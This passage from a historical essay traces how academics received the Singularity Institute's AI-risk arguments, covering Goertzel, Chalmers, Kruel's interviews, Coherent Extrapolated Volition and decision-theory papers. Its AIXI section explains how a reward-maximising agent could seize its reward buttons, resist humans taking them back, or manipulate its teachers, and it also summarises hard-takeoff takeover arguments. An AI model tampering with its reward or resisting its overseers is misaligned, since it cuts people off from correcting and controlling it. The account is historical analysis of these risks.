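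A remark by a Google engineer is more favorable but weaker as evidence. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed the institute's output in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who created Skype, recalled that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, had told AI developers at a conference in Oxford that "you really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says", though it was annoying to admit that he was right. Karnofsky later counted the lack of impressive endorsements against the institute. A signed statement from Looks would have been useful to him, but he had only Tallinn's recollection of the remark. Looks was also not a complete outsider, since he had worked with Goertzel and written software that went into OpenCog.

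In the same conversation, Tallinn said that AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the Friendly AI problem. He thought that pointing it out was by far the institute's most important contribution, though he considered his own knowledge of its research limited. The textbook similarly suggests that the AI experts who noticed Yudkowsky at all did so mostly because he raised a question.

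### Goertzel asks for the argument

Goertzel was the AI researcher who knew the institute best. He wrote that as director of research he had directed only OpenCog, and he remained an adviser. In October 2010, after a post about his own AGI project, commenters told him that he would kill everyone if he succeeded. One said that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". He replied with a long essay.

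The "Scary Idea" that Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, set out to reject is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. His complaint was that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" that this outcome was likely. He therefore put one together himself, from things people around the institute often said:

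1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning that it improves itself so quickly that people cannot stop it.
4. Unless the AGI was provably Friendly to begin with, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

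He thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first reasonably plausible. He rejected the second because human values have changed constantly over history and already take many forms, which suggested to him that they are robust. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but only after some system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. He said he had no strong sense of the odds on the fourth premise, and he expected researchers to learn them by experimenting with early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers.

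Goertzel also doubted that a proof of safety was feasible. A proof about a physical machine has to assume some theory of physics, and physicists revise their theories. The proof also needs a mathematically exact definition of "safe", which nobody had. He suspected that any system intelligent enough to matter, running on a realistic amount of hardware, would be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his GOLEM design came closer to provable Friendliness than anything the institute had made public, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

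Goertzel was an interested party, since he was trying to build what his critics wanted him to stop building. His counterarguments are not very rigorous either. Values that have changed a great deal over time could just as well be fragile, and someone who cannot estimate the odds of a disaster has little basis for calling it unlikely. A reader who gives a hard takeoff a 30% chance, and thinks half of such takeoffs would end badly, would put the chance of catastrophe at 15%. That is too low to justify the "highly likely" his commenters claimed, but most people would want a great deal of research done before anyone took the risk. Goertzel's essay counts against the commenters' strong claim but does not refute this weaker one.

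He was right that the argument was missing, though. Pieces of it existed in Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter, the Sequences and a 2008 paper by Omohundro on the drives that advanced AI systems would tend to develop. Readers had to assemble these themselves, as Goertzel did, and could never be sure the result matched what the institute believed. Muehlhauser more or less conceded this about a year later, when he wrote that a paper he had just co-written, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, was the first, apart from Chalmers's work, to summarise many of the institute's key arguments with the clarity of mainstream academic writing.

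### Chalmers writes it down

Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. He gave a talk at the 2009 Summit and turned it into an article, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, which the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published in 2010. The journal then printed 26 commentaries on it. In his 2012 reply, *The Singularity*, Chalmers said that people had already discussed all the main themes at length, but often outside academia and "often in non-rigorous ways". He had wanted to make the discussion more rigorous and bring it to philosophers and scientists. Quartz had made much the same criticism, but Chalmers thought the topic was worth treating more carefully.

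Chalmers's argument has three premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI, probably within centuries. The second is that if there is, AI that exceeds the human level, which he calls AI+, will follow within decades. The third is that if there is AI+, then within further decades there will be AI++, which is as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond mice. He concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. Each step assumes that no "defeater" intervenes, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build the next system. Chalmers numbered the premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which one was false.

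This partly worked. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of improvements can continue forever without getting very far if each is much smaller than the last. For example, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. Chalmers answered that his definition required each step to be at least some fixed size, which rules out such a series. A critic can still deny that AI systems will keep making steps of that size, but the dispute is then about a specific claim. However, only three of the seven thoroughly sceptical commentators engaged with the premises in detail.

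Eight of the commentators were AI researchers. By Chalmers's count, three of them (Marcus Hutter, Ray Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber) thought a singularity likely, and another three, including Goertzel, discussed the possibility sympathetically. The other two, McDermott and Igor Aleksander, were sceptical. As a group, the eight were much more sympathetic than the AAAI panel, probably because people who think a subject is silly seldom write papers for a symposium on it.

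The symposium is mixed evidence about the institute. It shows that a leading philosopher had found the topic partly through Yudkowsky and the Summit, and that an academic journal would give it two rounds of discussion. Shulman contributed a commentary with Bostrom. But Chalmers's three premises don't address whether the resulting machines would be dangerous, so his argument supports the idea of an intelligence explosion without supporting what Goertzel called the Scary Idea. The argument also came from a tenured outsider, though anyone at the institute could have set out those premises in the preceding ten years. If someone had, AI researchers who wanted to know what the institute's staff believed would have had a clear argument to dispute.

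### Kruel's emails

Alexander Kruel (XiXiDu) started emailing AI researchers in 2011, and Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the last interviews to 2013. He told the researchers he was not a journalist and wanted to estimate how aware academics were of the risks of AI. Kruel spoke of writing to many hundreds of people, and AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees. If he reached even 300, only about one in eight took part, and those who did were presumably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

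Kruel changed the wording of his questions as he went along. The final version, in *Interview series on risks from AI*, has six questions. He asked for the years by which the expert saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He asked how much harder it would then be to build something substantially better, and whether AI would ever overwhelmingly outperform humans at academic research. He also asked for the probability that an AI starting at roughly human level would improve itself to vastly superhuman levels within hours, days or five years. The last two questions were how important it was to study the risks beforehand, and how likely it was that self-modifying AI without a proof of safety would cause human extinction within a century.

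Twenty people gave all three dates, and AI Impacts reports medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. Most of this group found extinction implausible, even though they did not think human-level AI was centuries away. Pat Hayes, a veteran of the field, put the probability at "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Tim Finin of the University of Maryland said 0.001, and Peter Gacs said near 1%. Michael Dyer, by contrast, was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

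None of the questions named the institute, so it is not known how many of the 37 respondents knew its work, but a few answers give some idea. Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher who had fallen out with Yudkowsky, thought that making AI safe was essential and not very difficult. He accused the institute of a "monomaniacal dedication" to techniques that he said made safety impossible. Gacs had only glanced at LessWrong and thought its ideas came from Kurzweil. An anonymous respondent was very familiar with Yudkowsky and was surprised that none of the questions mentioned paperclips (the institute's stock example is an AI that destroys the world to make more of them).

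The most informative reply came from Nils Nilsson, a professor emeritus at Stanford and one of the founders of the field. He looked at LessWrong and called its goals "extremely important". He thought awareness of the risks was lower than it should be, and wanted work on safety to begin immediately and grow as AGI came closer. He named some people who were thinking and writing about these problems, including Omohundro and several academics who wrote about the ethics of robots, but nobody from the institute. Nilsson was about as sympathetic a reader as the institute could have hoped for among eminent AI researchers, but he had apparently not seen its publications.

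Some LessWrong readers thought the sceptics did not know enough. Rayhawk suggested asking whether they were familiar with mathematical theories of ideal AI, such as Hutter's AIXI agent, because unfamiliarity might explain their lack of concern. Kruel put the question to Hayes, who said he was familiar with the theories and did not think they had any direct relevance to AI practice, so Rayhawk's explanation does not apply to him. Several experts did misunderstand what Kruel was asking, and assured him that machines would have no emotions or lust for power. The institute's argument does not depend on either, because a machine designed only to answer a question could still harm people if it took over resources they need and used them for more computation.

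Kruel's wording was partly to blame. The first version of the extinction question defined "badly done AI" as self-modifying AGI that was not provably non-dangerous, which assumed the institute's view of the problem. The computer scientist Paul Christiano warned that such questions might make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments later. The comments under the interviews did not help either. One expert who read them remarked, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot."

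The series also included Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010. He told Kruel that AI was his number one risk for the century. DeepMind's founders had met Thiel, their first major investor, through the 2010 Summit. The Summit, which academics could easily dismiss as futurism, therefore had a greater effect on AI research than any of the institute's papers.

### AIXI and the reward signal

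AIXI is a case where the institute had a technical point but got no credit for it. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

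This definition leaves out the designer's wishes. The agent maximises the reward it receives, and the designer merely hopes that good work is the only way to get it. Suppose a trainer gives rewards between 0 and 1 by pressing buttons, and honest work earns an average of 0.6 a step. Over a million steps the agent would collect 600,000. If it spent the first thousand steps seizing the buttons, and could then give itself a reward of 1 at every remaining step, it would collect 999,000. Even if a failed attempt earned it nothing, seizing the buttons would be better whenever the chance of success was above about 60%. The agent would then have a strong reason to stop anyone from taking the buttons back, which is why the institute regarded such an agent as deadly.

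In 2012, in a discussion of Karnofsky's criticisms, Shulman said that Yudkowsky had made the informal argument "a while ago" and had convinced the people who came up with AIXI. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent accepts a "delusion box" that feeds it perfect rewards. Other researchers presented the first formal proofs, which Shulman called trivial, at AGI-11, an AGI conference in August 2011. Another commenter was dismayed, saying that if this was true, the institute had let "a huge, track-record-building accomplishment" slip away, and that a paper like that would have done a lot to answer Karnofsky.

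The dates support Shulman on the main point. Yudkowsky had discussed AI systems that tamper with their own rewards in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. In early 2003, eight years before the conference, he argued on a mailing list for AGI researchers that AIXI was unFriendly and that no pattern of rewards during its training could change that. Hutter himself also warned, in a 2003 introduction to AIXI, that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its rewards by manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He considered this a general problem with any intelligence superior to ours, and did not discuss an agent that takes over the reward signal and defends it. The claim that Yudkowsky convinced AIXI's originators rests on Shulman's word.

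In the AGI-11 paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave four kinds of idealised agent access to a delusion box, a device that lets an agent change its own inputs in any way. An agent that maximises reward, as AIXI does, sets the box to show it the highest reward for ever. Agents that seek a goal or try to predict their inputs correctly also use the box, because they too judge success by what they perceive. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, since it can learn nothing from inputs it has made up.

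Ring and Orseau went well beyond the informal argument. They specified the device exactly and found that the trouble extends to agents that do not maximise reward, with one exception that later researchers could study. Shulman did not know whether they had got the idea from Yudkowsky. If they had, he thought it had probably reached them by word of mouth through Hutter's and Schmidhuber's laboratories. Ring worked at Schmidhuber's, so that is possible, but he and Orseau could easily have thought of it on their own.

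Someone replied to the dismayed commenter that people would not have called such a paper huge, and that it would have sent only a modest positive signal. That sounds right for a proof that Shulman considered trivial, but the institute needed modest signals. A short paper in 2003 would have given AI researchers a specific claim about a specific agent, with Yudkowsky's name and a date on it. It would also have been an example of the rigorous AGI work that quartz could not find eight years later. The AGI conferences, which began in 2008, were a natural place for it, and the institute did send other papers to them.

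Orseau was also one of the people Kruel interviewed. He doubted that anyone could make an AI provably friendly, and wrote that "a provably friendly AI is a dead AI". He still considered the problem quite important, because an AGI that could copy itself and restore itself from backups might become far more powerful than humanity without being any more intelligent.

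## Blog posts or journals: the 2011 debate and the example of Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In early 2011, before he joined the staff, Muehlhauser urged the institute to write for the academics who had overlooked it. He had worked in IT and blogged about religion until the arguments of Yudkowsky and Chalmers, among others, persuaded him that little besides Friendly AI was worth working on. The institute accepted him as a visiting fellow and he quit his job. By then he had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the academic study of how machines should make moral decisions. He thought that on the most important issues the field still lagged behind Yudkowsky's thinking from around 2001.

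Muehlhauser (2011), in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, put part of the blame on the institute. He correctly noted that, unlike almost every other research institute of its age, it had "no publications in established peer-reviewed journals". He thought this let the staff work faster, because they did not have to read hundreds of mostly useless papers and then write their own in the style reviewers expect. But he also thought academics had not taken up the institute's ideas because nobody had explained them in academics' own language and journals.

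He gave five reasons to publish in journals. Many donors know the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would think more highly of an institute that published journal articles. Its views would look less like those of a cult. Staff could answer basic questions, such as why nobody should simply program an AI to maximise human happiness, with a short, well-referenced article instead of dozens of interlinked blog posts. Articles might also attract able people such as Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a philosopher interested in these problems who had perhaps never heard of Yudkowsky, or had no time for work that had not been peer-reviewed. Finally, publishing would invite criticism, some of it valid.

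Muehlhauser added the last reason only after it was suggested by a commenter, who called it the main purpose of any publication. The commenter had a point, because donors and reputation would be reasons to publish even if the institute's ideas were wrong, while criticism would help it discover the errors.

### Rewriting the 2004 paper

Muehlhauser had never published in a philosophy journal, which he said was mostly because he had not tried. He was passing on advice from people who had published in them. To illustrate the process, he imagined that it was 2004 and that he and Yudkowsky were writing *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* together for a journal.

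The hypothetical paper would start by citing earlier work on how to design an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically, or in ways people want. About two dozen such works existed in 2004, under names such as "artificial morality", "computational ethics" and Yudkowsky's own "friendly AI". The paper would then choose a term and define it. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" has no citations, although reading the two dozen works would have taken only a few weeks.

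*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduced its central term, "volition", with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though he asks for box A. Muehlhauser replied that philosophers already had words for this. The diamond is Fred's end, and box A is a mistaken means to it. His "fully informed desire", what he would want if he knew the facts, is for box B. A journal would expect authors to adopt one of the existing versions of this idea and cite the people who had worked it out.

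The established term matters because philosophers had already raised objections to the idea it names. In one of the major papers Muehlhauser pointed to, the philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that some knowledge of what a life is like comes only from living it. Having lived one kind of life may leave a person unable to appreciate another, so there may be no single, fully informed version of Fred to consult. This hardly matters if Fred only needs to know which box holds a diamond, but it matters a great deal in Yudkowsky's next example, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer and the question is what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. Yudkowsky noted that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, but he did not connect this part of the difficulty with anyone else's work.

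One commenter searched for the academic terms, found that some of his own objections to CEV were standard objections to theories of this kind, and asked what Yudkowsky had added. Muehlhauser did not know whether CEV overcame the standard problems. He thought he understood the basic plan, but he had tried to read the paper a few times and had become too confused to finish. If a sympathetic reader who had read most of the field's literature could not finish it, its obscurity was probably putting off other readers too.

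### Two kinds of extrapolation

Muehlhauser's most substantial criticism was that Yudkowsky used "extrapolation" for two different things. When Fred learns where the diamond is, he still wants it but changes his mind about how to get it. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" also includes what people would want if they "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Growing up among other people changes what someone wants for its own sake.

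In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and is rationalising. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who does not hate. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky did not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

Most people would agree about the murder, but the reasoning differs from that in the box example. An AI can check whether the diamond is in box B, but to conclude that Fred does not really want to kill Steve, it has to decide which changes in Fred's character to extrapolate. A Fred whose hatred had grown would give a different answer. Yudkowsky's solution was to let Fred's own wish to be a better person determine which changes to extrapolate. Someone could accept a machine that corrects their factual mistakes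 and still refuse one that acts on what a reformed version of them would want.

Yudkowsky treated the two together because he suspected that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would see regret after a change of character as much like regret after learning a fact. He also proposed a measure called "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a lot of education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible.

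This does not quite answer the criticism, because distance measures how hard a change is to explain or accept, not whether it alters a person's ends. A fact about physics can take years to explain without altering anyone's ends, while a bad-tempered man may readily agree that he would like to be calmer. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky later accepted that the distinction was useful, but said the paper did not discuss how to implement CEV in enough detail to need it.

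### Spread, muddle and the choice of journal

Two other coined terms were easier to replace. "Spread" describes an unpredictable wish. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on something random, unknown or too hard to compute. Muehlhauser would have written "uncertainty". "Muddle" describes self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Philosophers call that inconsistency or incoherence.

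"Incoherence" keeps almost all of the original term's meaning. "Uncertainty" is a less exact match, because a philosopher would want to separate real randomness from ignorance, and "spread" covers both. Muehlhauser allowed new terms if authors first explained their ideas in existing terms and showed why those were inadequate. "Distance" might have met that condition. Yudkowsky called all three quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them.

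Muehlhauser wanted better wording and more evidence. He thought a paper claiming that human wishes are complicated should cite affective neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces pleasure and desire. In his view, this research overwhelmingly supported Yudkowsky, so leaving it out had only weakened the case.

Once the third draft was good, Muehlhauser advised, the authors should send it to the philosophers whose work they discussed. He said philosophers get less attention than scientists and would probably send comments within a month or two if the draft was well written. The authors should then pick a journal, and newcomers might start with an established but less prestigious one. The major journals for a paper like CEV were specialist ones such as *Minds and Machines* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. After a few successes, newcomers could try a leading general journal such as the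 *Journal of Philosophy*, though he told them "don't get your hopes up."

He admitted that much of this was a "godawful slog", and suggested that people who had brilliant ideas but disliked such work should find a co-author who enjoyed research. He did some of the work himself soon afterwards. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), written for an academic book, recommended what philosophers call "ideal preference" theories as a promising basis for a machine's values, and included references on nearly every page.

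### Who were the readers?

Yudkowsky was unconvinced. He asked readers whether they agreed that, after a philosophy journal published the ideas, someone would have to write a separate essay for "anyone who actually wanted to know them". Most who answered disagreed. Muehlhauser pointed to Bostrom, whose journal articles on similar subjects needed no such essay, and said he found academic prose much easier to follow than the CEV paper.

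Yudkowsky conceded that Bostrom wrote clearly and that CEV needed rewriting. Sobel's article had provoked him. He had opened it hoping to find details he could use and gave up after a couple of pages. Muehlhauser agreed that the article was not a model of good writing but said it was one of the major pieces on the subject. Skipping it was understandable for a reader, but would have been a poor decision for an author whose theory it called into question.

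Yudkowsky's better objection was that philosophers "are not the actual audience". He wanted to reach the general public and competent AGI researchers, and thought rewriting everything for philosophy journals was a roundabout way to reach them. Muehlhauser answered that AGI researchers were the people who read *Minds and Machines* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. That was probably true of the few researchers who wrote about machine ethics. But most AI researchers published at conferences and would have been about as unlikely to see an article in *Minds and Machines* as a post on LessWrong, so Muehlhauser's plan suited the institute's philosophical ideas better than its technical ones.

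Another commenter doubted that journals were the obstacle. *Time* magazine had mentioned the institute's plan to build a Friendly AI, and the commenter thought that any curious specialist in machine ethics would surely look it up. Muehlhauser thought that some would, but that they would soon stop reading. Academics have more to read than they have time for, and peer review helps them choose. Specialists who opened the CEV paper would recognise the type of theory, see no reply to the usual objections, and doubt that the rest was worth their time.

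Yudkowsky also said that nobody at the institute except Shulman and himself could write such articles, and he was busy with his book. He thought that a professor might be able to supervise a young researcher in the Visiting Fellows programme, but that hiring one would not be easy.

### Four reasons against

On 10 April, Muehlhauser put the other side in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011):

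1. Articles on websites, including Yudkowsky's work and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have had more attention and more good effect than their counterparts in journals.
2. Journal articles take a lot of time, money and expertise to produce.
3. Authors have to get past reviewers' biases and journals' dislike of novelty.
4. It is easier to work with, and influence, established academics who have already cleared these hurdles, as Shulman was doing.

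He gave each reason only a sentence or so. When a reader complained that this was too little to change anyone's mind, he said he would probably not find time to elaborate.

One reply included an example for the first reason. The commenter had just read a dissertation on how to act when unsure what is right, evidently the one by Evan Williams that Shulman later mentioned to quartz. It came from Rutgers, which had one of the world's leading philosophy departments, and its introduction discussed Yudkowsky's self-published *Creating Friendly AI* at greater length than its other two inspirations. The example shows that a philosopher can find unreviewed work and build on it. The commenter still favoured publishing in mainstream venues, and one dissertation in ten years is slow uptake.

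Someone else pointed out that each of Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* had more citations on Google Scholar than his much older online introduction to Bayesian reasoning. The comparison is rough because the texts cover different subjects, but it suggests that academics cited formally published work more. Bostrom's preprints are also an odd example of avoiding journals, because he generally went on to publish in journals. A mathematician added that people in his field were somewhat more likely to read a preprint if a major journal had accepted it.

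Nobody seriously disputed that journal publication has drawbacks. One reader linked to figures for several journals that put the average wait at well over a year, approaching two. Another argued that the wait is worthwhile because an author who submits a pretty good paper gets back a detailed list of criticisms, and the paper has usually become a really good one by the time the journal accepts it.

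The same commenter thought reviewers mainly helped readers outside the author's speciality. An author posting on his own website "can say pretty much whatever he wants", and can misdescribe his opponents or cite only the studies that suit him. A specialist will notice this, but readers in XiXiDu's position need someone else to have checked the work.

### Perelman's proof

A commenter paraphrased a speaker at a sceptics' conference as saying that unpublished work might be correct but was not science. Another commenter replied with the example of Grigori Perelman, who posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture on arXiv in 2002 and 2003 but never submitted it to a journal. Mathematicians had been trying to solve the problem, which concerns three-dimensional spaces, for about a century. If Perelman's proof was not science, the second commenter argued, then being correct matters more than being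 scientific.

Others replied that the proof had since appeared in a book from the American Mathematical Society and in the *Asian Journal of Mathematics*. Other mathematicians wrote those versions, filling in the details of Perelman's terse argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute waited until 2010 to offer him its million-dollar prize because its rules required a published solution that had withstood scrutiny for some years.

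Perelman therefore managed without a journal, and his proof still got far more scrutiny than an ordinary article, because experts already wanted the answer and could tell whether he had it. By contrast, no academics were waiting for CEV, and a reader who finished it could not have said whether it was correct. Perelman also had a reputation, and one commenter wondered whether anyone would have noticed the upload if he had been "just some guy".

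The fourth reason, working through established academics, is partly self-defeating. Shulman usually appeared only in the acknowledgements of other people's papers. One reader noted that if he became a co-author, the institute would be publishing in journals after all. Staying in the acknowledgements may have been an efficient way to spread ideas, but donors and recruits looking for the institute's work would not find it there. Another reader suggested that Bostrom's institute in Oxford write for journals while the Singularity Institute did something else, but that would have left outsiders with the same problem.

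### Conversation as research

By June 2012, when the argument resumed, Muehlhauser was running the institute and firmly favoured papers. Alyssa Vance, another LessWrong writer, had argued that academic papers were a bad forum for discussion for reasons including long delays, paywalls and pressure to conform. In his reply, which became the exchange *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser accepted much of this. He wrote that almost all discussion of Friendly AI took place on mailing lists, on LessWrong and in person. The day before, he had talked with Yudkowsky, Christiano and Salamon for three hours, and they had covered more than a twenty-page paper could because they shared a lot of background knowledge that nobody had written up.

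He wanted papers for other purposes. They interested busy people who used peer review as a filter, and saved the staff from explaining everything in person. They also brought some credibility and showed that the institute could do research, which he said "We wrote some blog posts this month" did not show to most people. Writing them forced him to be clear and include references. By contrast, he thought every other paragraph of Yudkowsky and Hanson's long debate about the future of AI on their blog had five possible interpretations. He then noticed that he had not thought to list producing original research among his reasons, and declined to add it.

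The institute was not unusual in working informally, since mathematicians and physicists also work out ideas at whiteboards and by email. But in most fields, researchers eventually publish the results in a form that outsiders can criticize. A small group that shares unwritten assumptions can work quickly, but it is poorly placed to notice if one of those assumptions is false.

Vance suggested well-organised blog posts with citations as a compromise. Muehlhauser said these would take more effort than she thought, that Yudkowsky found such work very difficult, and that anyone who had made the effort might as well send the result to a journal. Another reader thought the difficulty was a reason to do it, because writing for publication would be good discipline for Yudkowsky and a proper literature search might show that someone had already had the idea.

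Vance also knew of a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a year getting one article accepted. Muehlhauser replied that academics put up with this because their careers depend on particular journals, whereas the institute's staff could go elsewhere if a journal demanded thirty hours of revisions they thought useless. This freedom was an advantage, though authors are not always good judges of which revisions their paper needs. Reviewers of two of Muehlhauser's own book chapters had sent a mixture of useful and useless comments. He used the useful ones, ignored the rest, and thought the chapters were significantly better for it.

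When Vance asked who had joined the cause because of a paper, he named Beckstead and Jason Matheny, and said he was still gathering data on others. Both had joined because of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's article in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* on how much future value humanity loses by delaying technology or dying out. These two cases are modest evidence for publishing in journals and better evidence for having someone who writes as clearly as Bostrom.

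### Ten years to a journal

The institute's work on decision theory eventually became a test of Muehlhauser's advice. That work began with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to other philosophers in 1969. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already filled the boxes, putting in the million only if she predicted that the player would leave the $1,000.

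Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about. The boxes' contents are already fixed, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever they are, so it recommends taking both.

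Each theory seems to give bad advice in some cases. Suppose a gene causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people like chewing gum, while gum itself gives some protection. Taking up gum would be evidence of having the gene, so evidential theory seems to advise against it, although it would help. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) wanted a theory that recommends chewing the gum and taking one box. He proposed that people should choose as if they were settling the output of the computation their mind carries out. The predictor's forecast depends on that output, but whether a person has the gene does not.

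Yudkowsky first presented timeless decision theory online, in pieces. When the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai complained that readers had wasted a lot of time guessing what Yudkowsky meant, Yudkowsky posted a quick summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and said that a proper account would take a "mini-book". The 2010 report on the theory is over a hundred pages long. Muehlhauser thought its style was much closer to academic writing than the CEV paper's, but still not fully academic.

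*Timeless Decision Theory* contains a small inconsistency that a careful referee would have asked Yudkowsky to fix. In its imaginary data on gum, 90% of chewers die of abscesses, but the breakdown by gene gives death rates for chewers of 89% and 8%, which cannot average 90%. Similarly, the overall death rate for people who avoid gum is 10%, but the breakdown gives 99% and 11%. The overall figures and the breakdown come from two different imaginary studies, and the argument does not depend on them.

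MIRI's researchers later replaced the theory with functional decision theory. In April 2017, MIRI (2017) announced a paper on it by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. In its *November 2019 Newsletter*, MIRI (2019) reported that the paper had been accepted by the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the journals for which Muehlhauser had told authors not to get their hopes up. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) appeared there the following May, ten years after Yudkowsky's report and three years after the first announcement.

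The title comes from a case in which Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and will die if Death is in the same city. Death has already chosen his city by predicting hers, and he is never wrong. In a version by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, she can also pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, and flip it to decide where to go. If she values her life at $1,000, buying the coin is worth $499 to her on average, and without it she is certain to die.

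Under causal decision theory, she should not buy the coin, because Death is already in one city or the other and the coin will not move him. If she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, going to one of them seems to be worth $500 (ignoring travel costs), more than the $499 she would expect with the coin. Levinstein and Soares summarize the rule in functional decision theory as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." Under this rule, she asks what would happen if her way of deciding produced a different answer. Death's prediction would then be different too, so every plan without the coin is worth nothing and she should buy it.

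*Cheating Death in Damascus* follows most of Muehlhauser's advice. It has an academic co-author and credits earlier philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and David Gauthier, with related ideas. It presents the new theory as a small change to the standard formula for causal decision theory, so a specialist can see where the two differ. It also acknowledges a serious gap. The theory requires supposing that a fixed mathematical procedure gives a different output, which is logically impossible, and nobody has a full theory of how to reason about such suppositions.

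### A referee explains

*Functional Decision Theory*, a closely related paper, did worse. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out the same theory at greater length and sent the paper to a philosophy journal. One referee, Wolfgang Schwarz, is a philosopher who works on decision theory and admires many of Yudkowsky's blog posts. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz recommended that the journal allow resubmission after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision.

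Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong. Under the theory, someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, should refuse, because a blackmailer who foresaw refusal would probably not have tried. Schwarz finds that insane, since the person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admitted that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises, and said his disagreement was not why he withheld approval, since he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in journals.

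He thought a publishable paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. In his view, this one met only the first standard. The paper switched between two questions, what would happen if the agent performed an act and what would happen if the theory recommended that act, as though they were the same. It did not mention Gauthier or Justin Fisher, whose proposals closely resemble its own, and it criticised causal theory while ignoring almost all the detailed versions of it.

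He also raised the problem of impossible suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. If the theory recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two would imply that the opaque box is empty, holds a million dollars, and contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares needed a way to block this inference but did not supply one.

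Several of these complaints match Muehlhauser's 2011 advice, although Schwarz was judging a different paper. He blamed the rejection mainly on a presentation that was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be", and denied that the authors' standing outside academia contributed to it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* has the same gap about impossible suppositions, but it cites Gauthier and is more careful about what the agent is supposing, which may help explain why it was accepted. However, two papers with different referees are weak evidence, especially when the leading philosophy journals reject almost everything.

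On LessWrong, *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* called some of Schwarz's criticisms unfair and others wrong. Another defender argued that someone facing the blackmailer cannot assume they are real, because they may be only a hypothetical person the blackmailer imagines to predict the response. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that he found no argument in the comment for why this should affect what it is rational to do.

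In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill wrote that many people in the LessWrong community took the theory very seriously but academic decision theorists did not. He noted that academics had said very little about it in public, with Schwarz as one exception. MacAskill published his own assessment, which was also negative, on a discussion forum rather than in a journal.

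## GiveWell's assessment, 2011 and 2012

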